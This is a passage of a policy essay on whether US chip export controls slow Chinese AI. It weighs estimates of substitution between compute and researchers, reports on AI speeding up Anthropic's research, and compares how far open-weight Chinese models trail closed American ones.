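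Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and studied how the companies' mix of compute and researchers changed with their relative price. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6. At that value, a 10 percent rise in the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use about 22 percent less compute per researcher.

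The other version accounted for the growing size of leading models. If useful experiments must be close to frontier scale, a company can run fewer of them each year with the same compute. In this version, the estimated elasticity fell to about zero. China's large supply of engineers could offset much of its chip shortage if the first result is right, but almost none of it if the second is. Whitfill and Wu had data from only four companies and could not settle which result was right.

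A simple model between these extremes comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose formula Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The form of this equation fixes the elasticity at 1, so it is not evidence on the question, but it does give a sense of scale. A laboratory with half the research compute of a rival needs about 1.8 times the labour to keep up, and one with a seventh of the compute needs about five times as much.

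All of this assumes that people supply the labour. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

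The range is wide, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the choice of tests. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Tadepalli accepts that research has sped up but attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He argues that if AI made each researcher more productive, Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and his estimate allows for the effect of that compute. His argument is about compute for research, so METR's finding about training compute does not rule it out.

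It is hard to tell whether faster progress comes from more computing power or from AI doing the research, because a company that buys more chips to run AI systems as researchers increases both. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that applies when progress doubles and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs".

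In Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute cuts progress by about 27 percent if labour stays the same. If AI supplied all the labour and the company also had to halve the chips running that AI, progress would fall by 50 percent. No company has automated all its research labour, but the closer companies get, the more a chip shortage also reduces their research labour, and the less China gains from training more engineers.

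This strengthens the case for controlling chips, for a reason that few people outside the AI companies were discussing in 2022. People still matter for now, because they choose the problems and build the systems in which AI does research. Chinese laboratories can also use capable open models as research assistants, but they would have to run them on chips from the same limited supply.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

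The measured gap between American and Chinese models is fairly small, but Chinese models ought to be well behind if American laboratories have seven times the compute and AI is speeding up their research.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long models whose weights anyone can download, including the best-known Chinese ones, take to match closed models. It takes each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

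The figure depends on the date and the index used. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days, and it grew by a day every day after that, although Kimi had not changed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that at Kimi's launch in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it above Fable 5.1 and behind only one other model.

Other researchers used different tests. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its general index from January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2 on both general and cyber tests. *How far behind are open models?*, written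 some time after R1's release, separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general tests, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general tests, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general tests | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tests | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
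| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that some open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, so the shortest estimates probably understate how far behind they are. A gap of half a year also gives limited protection. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, and it broke into each for about $1,000, without human help.

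McGuire's theory implies that the gap should be growing, but there is little sign of that so far. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its newer figure the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew, but only from about three months in October 2025 to four.

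Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that if AI now improves twice as fast, a three-month gap contains as much progress as a six-month gap did before. McGuire also insists that the controls are "biting now", since Chinese companies keep saying they lack compute. But he described a lead of 18 to 24 months as the kind that faster adoption could not make up for, and no estimate in the table is close to that. Based on Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, he expects the hardware gap to widen by late 2027. If it does, and the United States keeps its best chips out of China, but the best Chinese models are still only a few months behind, that will be strong evidence against the theory.

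The gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show what the export controls achieved, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. The controls could account for the whole gap of three months or more, or for none of it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind even though no export control keeps Amazon from buying chips, so a company can fall half a year behind for other reasons.

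Distillation narrows the measured gap between American and Chinese models, because some of the ability that tests find in a Chinese model may have come from an American one. Unreleased models can also make the measured gap smaller than the real one, since the leading laboratories may reach a score months before the public sees it. The figures also describe each country's best model, while the controls largely limit how many copies of it the country can run.

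Judging what the controls did requires comparing before and after, and Huawei's history makes that possible for chips. McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip and had TSMC make it. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, the company produced no new AI chip until 2024, and by then it was well behind Nvidia. The same comparison can't be made for Chinese AI models. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, after the first controls, so neither has built a model with free access to the best chips.
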